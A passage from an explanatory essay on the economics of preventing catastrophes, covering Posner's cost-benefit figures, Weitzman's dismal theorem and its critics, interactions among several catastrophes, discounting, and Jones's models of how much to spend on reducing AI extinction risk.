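Posner applied the method to the one hazard he had kept from each of his four classes, and he considered two sizes of asteroid. The table lists his loss figures. Parson supplied the spending figure for the collider because Posner held that nobody was spending anything to reduce that risk.

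| Hazard | Loss | Annual spending | Implied annual probability | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km asteroid | $600 trillion | $4 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 to 100 million |
| 2 km asteroid | $3 quadrillion | $4 million | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Strangelet accident | $600 trillion | $1 million at most | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 10 million (Posner's guess) |
| Abrupt climate change | $67 trillion (US only) | $1.7 billion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 1,000 to several per cent over the century |
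| Bioterrorism | $1 quadrillion (US only) | $2 billion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 (Parson's guess) |

Posner gets the $600 trillion figure for the larger asteroid by doubling the 6 billion deaths, to account for people who would never be born, and valuing each life at $50,000. The smaller asteroid kills 1.5 billion people, whom he values at $2 million each. He doesn't double the death count in this case because humanity survives.

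For the 10 km asteroid, the implied and estimated probabilities are close, so NASA's $4 million a year looks about right. For the 2 km asteroid, the estimated probability is 3,000 times the implied one. The expected loss is $12 billion a year from the smaller asteroid and $8 million from the larger one. Strangely, in Posner's figures the loss from human extinction is a fifth of the loss from the death of a quarter of humanity. This is because he cuts the VSL a hundredfold for the larger asteroid but not for the smaller one.

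The climate figure assumes a permanent 20% fall in American GDP, discounted at 3%. Posner's book put the implied probability at 1 in 388,000, but Parson found an arithmetic error and corrected the figure to 1 in 39,000. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports that Posner had already given the wrong figure in a 2005 talk in Washington. Posner also counted government spending on climate science but left out the roughly $3 billion spent on technology. Parson includes that spending, moves the disaster a few decades into the future, and gets about 1 in 10,000 a year. This is within the range that experts had suggested, so spending might be about right, or at most about ten times too low.

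Posner set gradual warming aside because he considered its cost too small to matter, citing an estimate of $4 trillion up to 2105. Parson points out that about half of this sum was what people would pay to avoid a 1% risk of a climate catastrophe, so the estimate was not for gradual warming alone. As for abrupt warming, Posner wrote in the 2008 chapter that no probability, high or low, could be put on it, which leaves nothing to compare the implied probability with.

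For bioterrorism, Posner imagined an attack that kills 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million, which makes $700 trillion, and raised the total to $1 quadrillion to include other harms. The magazine Reason objected that he counted only direct spending on biodefence and left out intelligence, military action against terrorists and medical research. Its reporter guessed that including these would raise the probability implied by the spending to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The objection is right in principle, but the guess looks too high, because it would require $100 billion to $1 trillion a year of relevant spending, and most of the American military budget would have to count as protection against bioterrorism.

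Posner also used cost-benefit analysis to decide when to act. In one example from the 2008 chapter, there is a 70% chance that warming will cause a loss of $1 trillion in 2024, in present value. Controls costing $500 billion would prevent it, and by 2014 scientists will know whether the danger is real. Paying for the controls in 2004 is worthwhile, because the expected loss is $700 billion. Waiting until 2014 is better, because the payment is then worth $372 billion when discounted at 3% a year, and the 30% chance that it won't be needed lowers its expected cost to $260 billion. Spending $100 billion at once on measures that speed up research and halve the later bill is better still, with a total expected cost of about $230 billion. (Posner gives $425 billion where the 3% rate yields $372 billion, but his ranking is the same.) The example assumes that nothing terrible can happen before 2014.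 Posner writes that if abrupt warming could strike earlier, that would be a reason for strict controls sooner.

### The collider's narrow failure

Posner weighed the benefits of a dangerous activity against its full costs for only one of the four hazards, the collider at Brookhaven. The machine cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, which comes to about $1.7 billion over ten years, discounted at 3%. Posner made what he called a "wild guess" that the research was worth $250 million a year, or about $2.1 billion on the same basis. Before counting the risk of catastrophe, the project has a net benefit of about $400 million.

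He then took 1 in 10 million as his best guess at the annual probability of disaster. Multiplying this by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years. Subtracting that loss turns the net benefit into a net loss of about $100 million.

It takes only a small change in the inputs to reverse this verdict. The following results use Posner's costs and discount rate.

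| Annual benefit | Annual probability of disaster | Value per life | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Ignored | – | Gain of $420 million |
| $250 million | 1 in 10 million | $50,000 | Loss of $90 million |
| $250 million | 1 in 50 million | $50,000 | Gain of $320 million |
| $250 million | 1 in 500 million | $50,000 | Gain of $410 million |
| $250 million | 1 in 500 million | $5 million | Loss of $600 million |
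| $200 million | Ignored | – | About zero |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | $50,000 | Gain of $6.3 billion |

With a benefit of $250 million a year, the project breaks even at an annual risk of about 1 in 12 million. Posner's guess is slightly higher than that, so the project fails his test. He chose a number between two upper bounds that physicists had derived, 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500 million per year. At their geometric mean, 1 in 50 million, the collider's benefits comfortably exceed its costs, and because both figures are upper bounds, the true risk could be lower still. Parson does a similar calculation and concludes that at a risk of 1 in 500 million, the collider needs benefits of at least $190 million a year. Posner's inputs give about $201 million, since even a perfectly safe collider needs $200 million a year to cover its costs.

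A writer for The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard's experimental physicists whether Posner's calculation was correct, and they unanimously said no. One of them, Gary Feldman, replied that risk-benefit analysis is useful only if the risk is not zero. Nobody can be certain that the risk is zero, but Feldman's reply shows how much the analysis depends on a guess about its probability.

Posner also made an argument that doesn't depend on the guess. He doubted that the collider would benefit society, since its purpose was to satisfy curiosity about the early universe, and he saw no clear reason why taxpayers should pay for that. If the benefit is close to zero, the project fails a cost-benefit test even without the risk from strangelets, and even a slight risk of catastrophe strengthens the case against funding it. Parson thinks this misses what people disagree about. Some regard the pursuit of fundamental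 knowledge as one of humanity's noblest aims, and others would prefer restraint. He expects them to decide on those grounds and, if they use figures at all, to produce them afterwards as justification.

### What spending reveals about probability

Inverse cost-benefit analysis resembles a rule from negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone who causes harm should be liable for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss. Parson notes that Hand left unclear whether he meant the total cost of all precautions and the total expected loss, or the cost of one more precaution and the loss it would prevent. Posner's inverse method compares totals, even though he had shown in 1972 that comparing marginal amounts leads people to take the right amount of care.

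To see when this matters, let E be annual spending on prevention and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. Suppose that spending lowers the probability according to

P(E) = kE<sup>−a</sup>,

where k is a constant and a measures how well prevention works. An extra 1% of spending lowers the probability by about a%. Society pays for prevention and also bears the remaining expected loss, so its total cost is

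E + P(E)L = E + kLE<sup>−a</sup>.

This is lowest when the last dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − akLE<sup>−a−1</sup> = 0.

Multiplying by E and rearranging gives E = a × kE<sup>−a</sup> × L. Since kE<sup>−a</sup> is just P, this means that

E/L = aP.

The left side is Posner's implied probability. When a government spends the right amount, the implied probability equals the true one only if a = 1. If prevention works poorly, with a = 0.1, a government that spends the right amount will appear to be spending a tenth of what it should.

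The objection is sound, but its force depends on the size of the gap. For $4 million a year to be the right budget for 2 km asteroids, *a* would have to be about 1/3,000, so doubling the budget would cut the risk by only about 0.02%. That is hard to believe, because more money for telescopes would find more of the dangerous objects and might give years of warning. For the 10 km asteroid, *a* = 0.5 would explain the whole gap, so the comparison shows very little. The climate comparison is no more useful, because the implied probability is already within the range of estimates. On Parson's guesses about bioterrorism, *a* would have to be between 1/50 and 1/5,000, which suggests that spending is too low if those guesses are even roughly right.

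The formula also assumes that extra spending always reduces the risk a little, which may be false. Parson says that if no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the risk is.

Posner accepted much of this. In the 2008 chapter he calls a large gap between implied and estimated probability "just a clue", because total and marginal costs differ. Suppose a $100 billion disaster has a 10% chance of happening. The expected loss is $10 billion, but spending $1 billion might reduce it to $500 million. A second $1 billion would then be a waste, because it could save at most $500 million. Spending of $1 billion implies a probability of 1%, so the spending looks far too low against the original 10% but too high against the 0.5% that remains. An analyst should therefore use the remaining risk. Parson complains that the book gave single estimates without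 asking how far existing precautions had already reduced the risks.

Posner makes the same point about bioterrorism. Current spending might have cut the annual probability of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, leaving an expected loss of $100 billion a year that no further spending could reduce. More spending might even increase the danger, because everyone who works on defences against engineered pathogens also learns something about how to use them.

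Posner defends the method by saying that it only has to detect very large gaps, and Parson is willing to tolerate it as a rule of thumb for that purpose. The tsunami example in Posner's 2006 paper avoids Parson's objection because it compares the cost of each precaution with that precaution's effect. This comparison is harder for bioterrorism, since nobody knows how much a given measure would lower the risk.

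### Lives at $50,000

Parson calls the cut in the value of a statistical life (VSL) Posner's "strangest proposal". People pay less to avoid a smaller risk. At a VSL of $5 million, someone would pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and $5 to avoid a 1 in a million chance. Posner claims that for risks just below 1 in a million, the payment suddenly drops to about 5 cents.

One of Posner's three reasons is that VSL studies don't cover such small risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, because the payments for bearing such risks would be a few dollars or less, and that missing evidence is no reason to assume a lower value. Another reason is that people have such difficulty grasping minuscule probabilities that they would "demand zero compensation" for bearing such a risk, as The Harvard Crimson quotes Posner. But people tend to overestimate small risks that they dread, and the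 end of the world is surely one of these.

Posner's remaining reason is an analogy with large risks. Most people would want far more than a sixth of $5 million to play Russian roulette, which carries a 1 in 6 chance of death. Posner suggests that if the value of a life is not constant for large risks, it may not be constant for tiny ones either. Parson answers that standard models of rational choice predict that the value varies for large risks but not for tiny ones. In these models, the value of a life is constant for all risks below about 1 in 1,000.

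The cut also conflicts with Posner's other adjustments. The annual risk from a 10 km asteroid is well below one in a million, so each life counts for $50,000. Over a century the risk is 1 in 750,000, which is above that threshold, so each life should count for $5 million. Measuring the risk per century instead of per year therefore raises the price of extinction a hundredfold.

Inverse cost-benefit analysis is also circular, because the analyst must choose the value of a life using the very probability that the method is supposed to help with. Posner used $7 million per life for bioterrorism because he saw no convincing reason to put the annual probability below 1 in 100,000. Had he believed it was below one in a million, he would have valued each life at $70,000 and the total loss at $7 trillion. The $2 billion budget would then have implied a probability of 1 in 3,500, and he would have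 concluded that the government was spending far too much. The calculation would have seemed to confirm whichever belief he started with.

Parson notes that Posner used the cut only for the 10 km asteroid and the strangelet accident, to get a lower bound. The cut is poorly supported, and it is also unnecessary, because Posner favoured more protection in both cases and restoring the full value would only strengthen his conclusions.

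### More protection of what kind?

Officials who find that a government should spend more on a risk must still decide what to buy. For asteroids, this is mostly an engineering question. Posner supported proposals for new telescopes, and Parson adds that someone would also have to develop a way to deflect any asteroids they found, and that no work on this was under way. Officials could then judge each proposal by how much it would reduce the risk. Given an expected loss of $12 billion a year from 2 km asteroids, a programme costing $100 million a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 1%.

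For bioterrorism, the main options include more police powers and limits on what scientists may study and publish. These measures would mostly reduce freedom, and Posner didn't try to put a price on that loss. He argued that civil libertarians exaggerated the harm. Parson thinks Posner was right to abandon cost-benefit analysis here, since it could not weigh liberty against security, but was too dismissive of civil libertarians. Parson concludes that cost-benefit analysis suits asteroids and climate change, where the aim is safety at a reasonable cost. He doubts that it can settle questions about colliders or terrorism, which depend on what kind of society people want.

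Other reviewers disagreed about whether such rough numbers were better than none. Stone thought that counting costs and benefits could correct biases in people's judgement of rare disasters. But he doubted that regulators would follow the results, and cited economists who had found officials ignoring expert advice even on water pricing. Fischhoff, in Issues in Science and Technology, thought that economics could help to frame the questions even where it could not settle how much to spend. A libertarian review, Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), called the $600 trillion price of extinction an unintentional *reductio ad absurdum* of the whole approach. To deal with the collider, it proposed ending government funding, on the grounds that no private investor would build such a machine.

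*Invading the Moon*, by the sociologist Kieran Healy (2004), compared Posner's method to a satirical blog post about an attack by moon men. The post put the expected cost of the attack at 1,500 and the cost of destroying the Moon first at 1,000, and concluded that destroying the Moon was the only rational choice. The satire works well against the collider calculation, in which the benefit and the probability are both guesses, but not against the asteroid calculation, which uses measured impact rates. Healy's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) accused Posner of dropping his own method because, when answering Washington Post readers' questions about terrorism, he now seemed to think that probabilities could not handle radical uncertainty at all.

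Posner assessed his four hazards separately, as if each were the only large claim on public money. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this approach can mislead a government that faces several possible catastrophes. Protection against one major catastrophe may use up enough of a society's income to change the value of protection against the next, so preventing all of them may be a mistake even if preventing each would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. The problem is negligible for a few telescopes, but could matter for measures that cost several per cent of national income.

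Later writers have used cost-benefit analysis with fewer special adjustments. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* argues that the standard method already supports much more spending on global catastrophic risks. Posner doubled the death toll to account for future generations, but this paper proposes that governments fund efforts to protect the distant future only as far as people alive today are willing to pay for them.

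American practice makes such arguments hard to apply. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, checks the costs and benefits of rules that agencies propose. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) points out that the office doesn't evaluate how agencies set their agendas, so a decision to do nothing about a catastrophic risk gets no cost-benefit review. The paper proposes that the office lead a regular review of catastrophic risks and possible government responses, so that agencies' inaction would be analyzed in the same way as their rules.

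## How much to spend when losses have fat tails

Posner's cost-benefit analysis gave each catastrophe one size and one probability. But climate change could turn out mild, severe or ruinous, and the expected loss is the sum of the losses from all these outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some hazards this sum has no limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, the theorem means that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce such a risk slightly.

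### The dismal theorem

The theorem starts from the idea that money matters more to people who have less of it. Economists often write this as

U(C) = C<sup>1−η</sup>/(1−η),

where C is consumption (what people have to live on, with today's level set at 1), U is the well-being it brings, and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. A common choice is η = 2, which makes U equal to −1/C. Halving consumption from 1 to 0.5 then lowers well-being by 1, halving it again lowers well-being by 2, and the next halving by 4. As consumption nears zero, well-being falls without limit. The value of a little extra consumption, called marginal utility, is C<sup>−η</sup>. With η = 2, it is 4 times today's value when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times today's value when consumption has fallen by 99%.

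The other assumption concerns what people know about the future. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If people know s, expected marginal utility is finite:

E[C<sup>−η</sup>] = exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

For something like the effect of warming on the economy, people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations. A large s is always possible, because an unstable system can, by luck, produce data that vary little. Averaging over all the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail.

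Let y be the size of a fall in the logarithm of consumption. Under Student's t, the probability of a fall of size y shrinks only like 1 divided by a power of y, while marginal utility grows like e<sup>ηy</sup>. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so beyond some size, larger disasters add more to expected marginal utility than smaller ones do, and the expectation is infinite. More observations raise the power, so this growth begins at a larger y, but no finite number of observations makes the expectation finite.

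The expected marginal utility of future consumption determines how much people should give up today to secure one more unit of it. If that expected marginal utility is infinite, any sacrifice short of everything is justified.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives a simpler example in which warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, so 10°C reduces it by 91%. He compares a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution for T with a fat-tailed (Pareto) one, both chosen to give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The last two columns below show expected marginal utility, calculated from his formulas with η = 2 and ignoring all warming above the level in the first column.

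| Warming | Chance of at least this much, thin tail | Chance, fat tail | Expected marginal utility up to this level, thin tail | The same, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 10°C | 0.7% | 4.1% | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| 20°C | 0.005% | 1.7% | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| 100°C | 2 in 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.2% | 13.0 | 41.4 |

An analyst using the thin tail can stop at 20°C and leave out almost none of the total, but with the fat tail the total keeps rising as the analyst includes higher temperatures, even ones that make no physical sense.

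Data on ordinary outcomes cannot show which tail is right. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) fitted a normal and a Pareto distribution to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 12°C is about 3 in 10 billion under the normal distribution and 8 in 1,000 under the Pareto. After further research, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C in 2021, but that range gives little information about the far tail.

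The theorem requires severe damage as well as a fat tail for temperature. In DICE, the best-known economic model of climate change, warming of 10°C costs 19% of world output. Weitzman calculates that if this happened two centuries from now, it would be equivalent to the economy growing by 1.9% a year instead of 2%. A model with such mild damage will make extreme warming look unimportant however likely it is. William Nordhaus, who created DICE, had not meant its damage formula to apply at such high temperatures.

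### Can a limit on losses rescue the calculation?

Nordhaus, the theorem's leading critic, accepted in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, one of which is that well-being falls without limit as consumption nears zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, people would have to pay a large share of world income to deflect it even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should.

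The tail must also be very fat for expected marginal utility to be infinite. If the probability density of consumption shrinks like C<sup>k</sup> near zero, η must be at least k + 1. To estimate k, Nordhaus collected output figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looked at ten-year declines caused by wars, revolutions and other shocks. For declines of more than about 15%, k was around 4, so η would have to be about 5, while economists usually put it at 2 or 3.

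This evidence is weaker at the extreme. For declines of more than 70%, the estimate of k fell to 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the worst observations all came from Liberia. A country in collapse can also trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which the whole world could not do.

Nordhaus also tried to put an upper bound on the temperature, using 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity is at most about 12°C. Weitzman had already objected that a physical limit on temperature would not settle the matter, because nobody knows how much damage 12°C would do.

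Pindyck rejects the theorem's weakest assumption, that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Consumption near zero usually means death, and people place a very high but finite value on avoiding death. He therefore puts a ceiling on marginal utility, which makes its expected value finite whether the tail is fat or thin. He shows that, with this ceiling, a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. If marginal utility in his example stops rising at 8°C of warming, when consumption has fallen by 89%, its expected value is 12.2 with the thin tail and 11.0 with the fat one. The thin-tailed distribution gives about twice the chance of warming between 2 and 4.5°C, and when the ceiling is low, this outweighs the fat tail's higher chance of extreme warming. If marginal utility stops rising at 20°C instead, its expected value is 13.0 with the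 thin tail and 20.8 with the fat one.

So a ceiling restores finite answers, but the answer depends on where the analyst puts it. This was Weitzman's main reply, and his original paper already contained a ceiling. He introduced a number, here called λ, for the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own end. It works like a value of a statistical life for civilisation, measured in years of consumption. With η = 2, his formula for well-being becomes

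U(C) = 1 + λ − 1/C,

with death counted as zero, so that life today is worth λ. Suppose society faces a probability p of destruction and could remove it by giving up a share w of its consumption. The most it should pay is the share that makes the safe but poorer life exactly as good as the gamble:

1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − p)λ.

Solving for w gives

w = λp/(1 + λp).

Weitzman considers a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Studies put the value of a statistical life at very roughly 100 times annual consumption, which makes λ about 100 for one person. At that value, society should pay up to 33% of its consumption to remove the risk. He suspects that λ should be much higher for civilisation as a whole, though no experiment or market can show which value is right. If λ is 1,000, society should pay up to 83%.

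The same formula justifies only a small payment to avoid Nordhaus's asteroid. With λ = 1,000 and a 1 in 100 million chance of destruction, society should pay at most 0.001% of its consumption. For a chance of 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>, it should pay practically nothing. The uncertainty about λ matters most when the probability is at least one in several thousand.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, also argues that a policymaker who gives a 50% chance to a thin-tailed model and 50% to a fat-tailed one should lean towards the fat-tailed model rather than take a position halfway between them. Averaging the two only halves the probabilities in the fat tail, so the combined distribution is still fat-tailed. He compares the policymaker to a homeowner whose two advisers seem equally credible but disagree about whether the house needs fire insurance. The homeowner should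 lean towards buying it.

Nordhaus preferred to tighten climate policy gradually and correct course as scientists learned more. Weitzman thought this relied too much on faith. By his rough figures, about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air remains after a century and about 20% after a thousand years, so a warning may come too late to help. Still, he admitted he could not say how much more countries should spend on cutting emissions.

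Nordhaus and Pindyck have the stronger argument about the infinity, but Weitzman is right that a finite answer can still depend on assumptions nobody can test. An analyst can check for this with a procedure Nordhaus describes for earthquakes. A planner works out how far from a fault to allow buildings, first ignoring any earthquake rarer than once in 100 years, then any rarer than once in 1,000 years, and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, the tail does not matter much. If it keeps growing, the result is only as reliable as the choice of cut-off. Phillips-Robins recommends that American agencies consider fat tails in their cost-benefit analyses and add a qualitative justification whenever the result depends on uncertain estimates of tiny probabilities.

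Weitzman thought the theorem mattered more for some hazards than for others. The hazards he compared with climate change included biotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics and "runaway computer systems". Astronomers can measure the risk from asteroids, so uncertainty does little to fatten the tail of possible losses. He judged climate change the most worrying, though he conceded that this might be little more than intuition.

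### Several catastrophes at once

A government willing to pay a lot to prevent one catastrophe still has others to deal with, and economists can compare them by expressing the value of prevention as a permanent tax on consumption. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, use this measure for a general catastrophe that could be a pandemic, a nuclear attack or a depression. They infer from American data on investment, interest rates and share prices that people behave as if such a shock had about a 1.5% chance of striking each year and would destroy about 30% of the country's capital on average. These estimates reflect investors' beliefs, which may be a poor guide to disasters that have never happened.

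Martin and Pindyck's warning against judging catastrophes one at a time rests on the same kind of tax. Let w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> be the largest taxes people would accept to avert each of two catastrophes alone, and w<sub>12</sub> the largest they would accept to avert both. With η = 2, their model gives

1/(1 − w<sub>12</sub>) − 1 = [1/(1 − w<sub>1</sub>) − 1] + [1/(1 − w<sub>2</sub>) − 1].

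Suppose people would pay 20% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe alone. Each bracket is then 0.25, so 1/(1 − w<sub>12</sub>) is 1.5, and people would pay 33% to avert both, not 40%. Now suppose that averting each one costs 19%. Either project passes the test by itself. If the government carries out both, people keep 0.81 × 0.81 = 66% of their consumption. The two projects together are worthwhile only if people keep at least 67%, so people are worse off than if the government had done neither.

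The reason is that the risk of each catastrophe lowers expected future consumption, and a further loss harms people more when they are poorer. Once the government has averted the first catastrophe, people can expect to be richer, so averting the second is worth less. In this example, that value falls from 20% of consumption to about 17%.

Martin and Pindyck apply the model to seven hazards: a "mega-virus", a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Their inputs are rough guesses, including a cost of between 1% and 4% of consumption to avert each hazard. Each project passes the test on its own. With η = 2, however, the best policy is to avert five hazards and accept the risks from climate change and earthquakes. Averting the climate catastrophe costs 4% of consumption. It is worth 4.8% by itself, but only about 3.4% once the government has averted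 those five. With η = 4, the best policy includes the climate project, because a higher η puts more weight on the most damaging events.

Governments should therefore start with the projects that offer the most protection for their cost. On these figures, preventing the mega-virus is worth 16% of consumption and costs 2%, so the government should fund it whatever else it does. When two projects are each worth only 0.1% of consumption, there is almost no interaction between them.

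### Discounting and people not yet born

Most of the harm from a catastrophe may fall on people who are not yet alive. Economists often choose the discount rate for future consumption with the formula

r = ρ + ηg,

where ρ is the rate at which people care less about well-being merely because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. With ρ = 0, η = 2 and growth of 2% a year, the rate is 4%. All of it comes from the assumption that future people will be richer and so will need the money less.

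A catastrophe could make that assumption false. If people a century from now have half of today's consumption, g is about −0.7% and the discount rate is −1.4%. A dollar is then worth four times as much to them as to people today. An analyst who discounts every possible future at 4% therefore gives the worst ones far too little weight. Weitzman concluded that the dispute among climate economists over ρ may matter less than how they treat catastrophes.

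For extinction, ρ matters a great deal. Suppose the population stays constant, every year of human life is equally good, and humanity faces an annual chance h of dying out from other causes. The value of surviving the present danger, measured in years of human life at today's scale, is

1/(ρ + h).

If h is 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 99 years when ρ is 1%, about 900 years when ρ is 0.1%, and 10,000 years when ρ is zero. By comparison, Posner made a modest adjustment when he doubled the death toll to allow for future generations.

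Martin and Pindyck found that preventing one economic disaster makes it less worthwhile to prevent the next. The formula also implies the opposite for extinction risks, where reducing one makes it more worthwhile to reduce the others. If ρ is zero and a government halves the other risks of extinction, the expected future becomes twice as long, so removing the present danger becomes twice as valuable.

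### Spending justified by present lives alone

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that the lives of present citizens are enough to justify spending much more on prevention. They therefore think it would be a mistake for voters who reject longtermism to conclude that the case for prevention fails too. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future should be among our main moral concerns, and with ρ near zero it can justify enormous sacrifices to prevent extinction.

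They consider a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The United States has about 330 million people. If the catastrophe would kill all of them, the package prevents

0.001 × 330 million = 330,000

expected deaths, at a cost of about $1.2 million each. If it would kill half of them, the cost is $2.4 million each. Both figures are well below the $7 million that Posner gave for a statistical life. The calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations altogether.

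The most doubtful input is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. It depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how well the measures would work, and nobody has a record of successes and failures from which to estimate either. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the package needs to lower the risk by only about 0.017 percentage points, a sixth of the assumed reduction, to break even at $7 million per life. A sceptic who thinks the total risk is below 0.017% would still reject it. Martin and Pindyck's interaction matters little here because the package costs $40 billion a year, less than 0.2% of American output.

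Longtermists raise a different objection, that counting only present lives justifies too little spending. A sealed refuge for a few thousand people would probably fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it would save few lives per dollar, but it might allow humanity to recover from a disaster that killed everyone else. Shulman and Thornley reply that a democratic government should not impose heavy costs on citizens for a moral view most of them don't hold. They therefore limit such spending to what present citizens are willing to pay. This is a reasonable limit on what governments may do, but it doesn't show that longtermists are wrong about how much is at stake.

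### How much risk to accept from AI, and how much to spend reducing it

Advanced AI complicates the calculation because it could also make people much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studies this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society chooses how long to run the AI, and after it stops, consumption stays at the level it has reached.

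Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the gain from growth exceeds the expected loss of life. Society should therefore stop when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ extinction risk,

which here is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Jones puts the ratio on the left at about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and gain less from additional consumption. How fast it rises depends on η.

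| η | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

With η = 1, well-being rises without limit as consumption grows, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η = 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth cannot make up for much risk. Jones finds that people would accept considerably more risk if AI also lengthened their lives, because they would then be trading one risk of death for another.

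That model treats the danger as fixed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks what society should pay to lower it. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death from AI is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP annually, if the spending removed the risk. In most cases Jones examines with his full model, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

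A simplified one-year version shows how much depends on whether the money works. Let x be the share of GDP spent on safety, δ<sub>0</sub> the risk without any spending, φ the part of the risk that money could remove, and α the effectiveness of spending. The remaining risk is

δ(x) = δ<sub>0</sub>(1 − φ + φe<sup>−αx</sup>).

Let V be the value of a life in years of GDP per head, about 120 if a life is worth $10 million. Society wants to minimise the sum of its spending and the expected loss, x + Vδ(x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

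x = ln(αφδ<sub>0</sub>V)/α,

or no spending at all if αφδ<sub>0</sub>V is less than 1. The table assumes a 1% risk, half of which money could remove.

| α | Share of the removable risk eliminated by spending 1% of GDP | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 9% |
| 4 | 4% | 22% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 4% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Society should spend nothing if spending achieves very little, a great deal if it is moderately effective, and only a little if it is highly effective, because a small budget then removes most of the risk. The best budget also depends on the size of the risk, about which AI experts and superforecasters disagree widely. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best budget is zero when α is 10 and about 2% of GDP when α is 100.

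Nobody has measured α for AI safety. A government could learn something about it by funding a modest programme first, since under the formula the first dollar is worth spending whenever αφδ<sub>0</sub>V exceeds 1. If the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, spending 0.1% of GDP needs to eliminate only about 0.17% of the removable part to meet that condition.

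## Precaution when probabilities are unknown

Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, whether they are single figures like Posner's or fat-tailed distributions like Weitzman's. For engineered pathogens and advanced AI, the probabilities come mostly from expert judgement, and some economists think they are worthless.

Their objection goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. Under uncertainty, now called Knightian uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no basis for the probabilities. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line, and his examples of what cannot be known included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years.

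Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, adds a middle case that he calls bounded uncertainty, in which officials know only that a probability lies between, say, 1% and 5%. Bounds are often enough to decide whether to regulate. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits could be anything from $150 million to $5 billion, the government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This is a simple case of break-even analysis, in which officials work out how large the benefits must be to cover the costs and then ask whether the benefits could fall short. The method gives no answer for a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere between zero and $900 billion.

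One old suggestion for such cases is to treat all outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If the analyst splits "no catastrophe" into large benefits, small benefits and no effect, the chance falls to 25% without any new evidence about the technology.

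### The precautionary principle

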